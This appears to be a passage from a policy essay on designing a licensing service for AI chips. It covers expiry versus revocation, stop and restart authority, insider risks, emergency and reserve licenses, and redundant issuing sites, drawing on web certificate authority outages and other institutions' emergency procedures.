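Restarting takes time too. If chips renew at the last minute, a stop of three and a half days leaves half the fleet waiting for licenses, and the other half will need them within the next three and a half days. Under a rate cap of 8,000 seven-day licenses an hour, clearing the queue would take about five days. If the cap limits total licensed time rather than the number of licenses, the service could instead issue one-day licenses and have every chip running in about ten hours.

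### Expiry instead of revocation

Web certificate authorities can revoke a certificate before it expires, but ISRG's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* says that revocation "doesn't work very well". ISRG's certificate authority, Let's Encrypt, therefore also offers certificates that last only 160 hours. Industry rules don't require such short-lived certificates to carry revocation information, according to webhosting.today's *Let's Encrypt changes its root certificates on May 13* (2026). The maximum lifetime for this exemption was first ten days and later seven, as a footnote to the ballot proposal *SC-081* explains. So the web industry already accepts expiry as a substitute for revocation when certificates last about as long as the example fleet's licenses.

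Revocation would work even less well for chips. Petrie chose a dead man's switch, which stops a chip unless permission keeps arriving, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place. A regulator could make chips stop unless they received a new revocation list every day, but this would have little advantage over one-day licenses, since the chips would need a daily message either way.

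ISRG recommends renewing six-day certificates every two to three days, so that they remain valid for another three or four days if an outage prevents renewal. A chip regulator could similarly let owners renew their licenses with four days left. A false license could then keep a chip running for up to 11 days after the false license is discovered.

### Stops at web certificate authorities

Let's Encrypt stopped all certificate issuance on May 8, 2026. Two certificates linking its new root keys to its old ones lacked a field that industry policy required, according to Let's Encrypt's *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026). Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026), a copy of the status updates, shows that Let's Encrypt announced the shutdown at 18:37 UTC and the restart at 21:03. Let's Encrypt resumed issuance from its older root and could still revoke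 certificates from the new one.

The stop affected the database company MongoDB within an hour. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations due to Lets Encrypt Outage* (2026) reported at 19:33 that customers' database clusters were impaired, and MongoDB closed the incident at 22:07. Few existing certificates can have expired in that time, since the vast majority from Let's Encrypt last 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, so the affected customers were probably those that needed new certificates. A stop in chip licensing would similarly first affect owners of new chips and of chips that had lost their licenses in a restart.

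An earlier stop shows how long it can take to act on a decision. On September 27, 2024, a routine review found that two sections of Let's Encrypt's published policy contradicted each other. Staff found the problem at 19:30 UTC, declared an incident at 19:43, halted issuance at 20:19 and resumed at 20:38 (Let's Encrypt, 2024). The halt began 49 minutes after staff found the problem and lasted 19 minutes. In 49 minutes, a chip licensing service running at 8,000 licenses an hour would sign about 6,500.

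In *Public comments on "No Meaningful Subject Distinguished Name"*, the engineer on call explained that the time was spent understanding the problem, joining a call and logging in. Anyone at Let's Encrypt can declare an incident, but only a few people can run the script that stops issuance, and only from special laptops. The script makes the system that receives customers' requests return an error. That is enough for a compliance problem, but a chip regulator's stop command, like its rate cap, should be enforced in the HSM or the signing program, where an insider couldn't bypass it.

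Finding the affected certificates took nearly four days, partly because the first search missed some. If a chip regulator took as long to identify false seven-day licenses, most of their term would already have passed.

Technical faults have caused longer stops. On July 21, 2025, Let's Encrypt's service for requesting certificates failed for nearly eight hours, although some customers got partial service back after about two and a half hours. Google's certificate authority halted issuance for about nine hours on February 17, 2026. It first predicted a fix in about eight hours, later said it needed another two hours, and finished within one hour of that update (Google Trust Services, *Status Dashboard*, 2026).

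A chip would have kept working through any of these stops if its owner had renewed two days early and the chip hadn't restarted. But none of the stops involved a suspected insider, and one that did could last longer. Microsoft took months to identify Kvashuk.

### One person to stop, two to restart

One person should be able to stop the service, just as one person can lower the rate cap. A few people outside the agency, such as the auditor who receives the alarms, should have the same power in case the employee on call is the insider.

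Restarting should require approval from two people, since an insider would want to resume before anyone had found the problem. They should confirm that the service is running the approved policy and that the suspect chips are off the batch list. The person who ordered the stop can explain why, but shouldn't be able to veto the restart.

Lido, a service that lets people commit cryptocurrency to help run the Ethereum blockchain, separates these powers in a similar way. Its *CircuitBreaker* proposal describes committees that can pause parts of the system but can't resume them. Once a committee has paused a part, it needs a vote of Lido's members before it can pause that part again. A pause ends automatically after 21 days, a limit chosen to allow for two five-day votes, a four-day waiting period and a week to prepare.

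A chip regulator couldn't take 21 days, because the whole example fleet would be dark in nine. It has to fit its decisions into the two days that early renewal provides. A workable rule might be:

- One person can stop the service for 24 hours.
- Two people can extend the stop by another 24 hours.
- A longer stop needs a larger group, such as four people out of six, with at least one from outside the agency.

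Lido's previous arrangement also required more people for longer pauses. Three of six committee members could pause certain functions for 11 days, according to Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, but making a pause indefinite required five of six, according to *LIP-28*. No one used the arrangement in three years, so it provides little evidence of how such committees behave in a real emergency.

Drills can at least show whether people are available. *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* describes one in which Lido's committee had to respond to a simulated flaw, and every signer could be reached. Let's Encrypt stopped issuance on its test system for about three hours in a March 2026 drill, according to IsDown's *Staging* (2026).

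### An insider who stops the service

If a dishonest employee stopped the service for 24 hours, early renewal would protect most owners, but chips that lost power and had no stored license could not run until the service resumed. If each chip restarts four times a year, about 11,000 would restart that day. At $2 per chip per hour, their owners would lose at most about $260,000 in total. An insider who waited for a power cut at a site with 100,000 chips could cost the site's owner up to $4.8 million.

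The time limit must apply to the service as well as to each person. If ten employees could each order a 24-hour stop, someone with all their passwords could keep the service down for ten days, which is long enough to stop every chip. The regulator could allow only one such stop in any seven days and suspend the power of anyone who uses it until two others restore it.

Automatic limits could also let an insider end a justified stop by keeping the approvers from extending it, for instance by locking their accounts. When a stop lapses, the service should therefore resume in a restricted mode, issuing only one-day licenses, and only to chips on the last batch list approved before the alarm. This would let lawful owners keep working without letting an insider add chips. The restricted mode shouldn't last long, since it would need a million signatures a day and might use up one of each chip's scarce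 fuses daily under Petrie's 2024 design.

### Emergency licenses

Some owners can't wait for an investigation to end. For example, a hospital's chips might lose their licenses in a power cut just after the licensing service stops. For these cases, the regulator needs an emergency licensing process that an insider can't easily abuse.

*How Google protects its production services* (2024) describes the company's comparable procedure for emergency access to its most critical systems. An employee has to explain the request and get another person's approval, and the access usually lasts less than a day. The security team audits every case afterward. One person can act alone only during a lockout, when employees can't get into the systems in the normal way. That person uses keys that Google keeps offline in tamper-resistant hardware, and the system records the whole session.

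A chip regulator could do without that exception, because early renewal gives it up to two days to bring a second person to the HSM. The rules for emergency licenses could be as follows:

1. Two people approve a list of chips and record the reason.
2. Each license lasts one day.
3. Every chip was on the last batch list approved before the alarm.
4. An outside auditor reviews the decision within three days.
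5. Two different people must approve any second day.

Two corrupt approvers could then keep a known chip running for one extra day, but couldn't license a new one. The regulator should approve these rules in advance, as a separate policy that the HSM recognizes. Otherwise staff would have to switch off the normal checks during an emergency, when an insider would most want them off.

Breakglass mechanisms, named after the glass over a fire alarm, bypass a system's normal controls. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), part of Google's security engineering guidance, recommends restricting them to a few people, monitoring every use and testing them regularly. It also warns that frequent use can make breakglass seem routine. At Google, an employee's own team usually reviews each use, because colleagues are the most likely to notice that someone didn't need the access.

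Barrett and colleagues also point out that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a suspicious request from a manager. They suggest letting approvers refer a decision to a security team afterward. In chip licensing, referral could come too late to prevent harm, but the one-day limit would keep the harm small.

### A lawful owner refused by mistake

Suppose a bribed clerk falsely reports 500 of a lawful owner's chips as stolen. With early renewal, the first chips stop two days after their renewals fail and the last about a week later. If the chips then stay off for a week, the owner loses $168,000. But if the report is true and the regulator ignores it, a thief gets to use the chips for another week.

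One-day licenses reduce both risks. While two people investigated for up to seven days, the service could renew the disputed chips' licenses daily instead of weekly. An honest owner could keep using the chips, and the regulator could cut off a thief within about a day of deciding to. To stop thieves from disputing every report to gain a week, the regulator could require each chip to produce a fresh attestation in front of an inspector within two days. O'Gara and colleagues mention another compromise, in which a chip whose license has expired runs at reduced capacity instead of shutting down.

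A single employee's hold on a customer should also expire, perhaps after 48 hours, unless two people confirm it. The service should immediately tell the owner about a hold, using contact details that the employee can't change. Two people who had no part in the hold, at least one of them from outside the agency, should decide any appeal. If they don't decide within the seven days, the chips should go back to weekly licenses unless a larger group votes to cut them off.

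It is harder to decide how much to tell a refused owner. Barrett and colleagues note that detailed reasons help honest users fix mistakes but also help attackers work out the rules. They propose giving a refused user a reference code that support staff can use to look up the reason. A chip regulator could give every refused owner such a code and explain the reason fully after verifying the owner's identity. Appeal reviewers should always see the full reason, so that a dishonest clerk cannot use a vague one to conceal an improper refusal.

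### Reserve licenses and a second site

Petrie's licenses last several days, which leaves time to deliver new ones by satellite link or storage device if the network fails. In the 2025 design, each chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, so a site with 100,000 chips would send about one gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. A courier would have to take the numbers to the issuer and bring the licenses back, whereas licenses of the 2024 type only have to be delivered to the site.

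These delivery routes don't help if the issuer has stopped. Under the 2024 design, the regulator could sign one reserve license for each chip every week and leave the set with an outside organization. If the service failed for more than two days, two people could release the reserve licenses, except those for chips with an open theft report. Storing the licenses with chip owners would be faster but would let a stolen chip run for another week.

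License IDs limit the damage from a leak, because a chip can't use a reserve license after starting one with a higher ID. Even if someone leaked a year's reserve licenses, each chip could use only the latest one.

Reserves still reduce the regulator's control somewhat. Petrie notes that the regulator has to balance convenience for owners against its ability to halt chips in an emergency. This trade-off matters most for plans such as the one in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which would withhold licenses as a "pause button" for AI development. With early renewal and a one-week reserve in every chip, a complete pause would take 16 days instead of nine. The decision to impose such a pause should go through the legal process that created the scheme, not through an employee's power to stop the service for a day.

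Chips of the 2025 type can't use reserves, so a second issuing site matters more for them. The sites must not depend on the same equipment. In July 2025, Let's Encrypt lost service in all its data centers because they relied on one cluster of internal name servers. The fault also affected the tools engineers needed to diagnose it, according to Let's Encrypt's *2025.07.21 Complete API outage* (2025). Let's Encrypt has since planned separate clusters for each data center.

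A second site also gives an insider another place to get licenses, so a stop order has to reach both. If the sites lose contact, a stop ordered at one may not reach the other. Each site could then be limited to its own share of the batch and to one-day licenses until they reconnect.

Destroying the signing key would do more damage than any halt in licensing. Petrie warns that if an attacker deleted every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled. The regulator couldn't switch chips of the 2025 type to a new key. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places far apart. Different people should guard each backup, and no one who can stop the service should be able to delete a key on their own.
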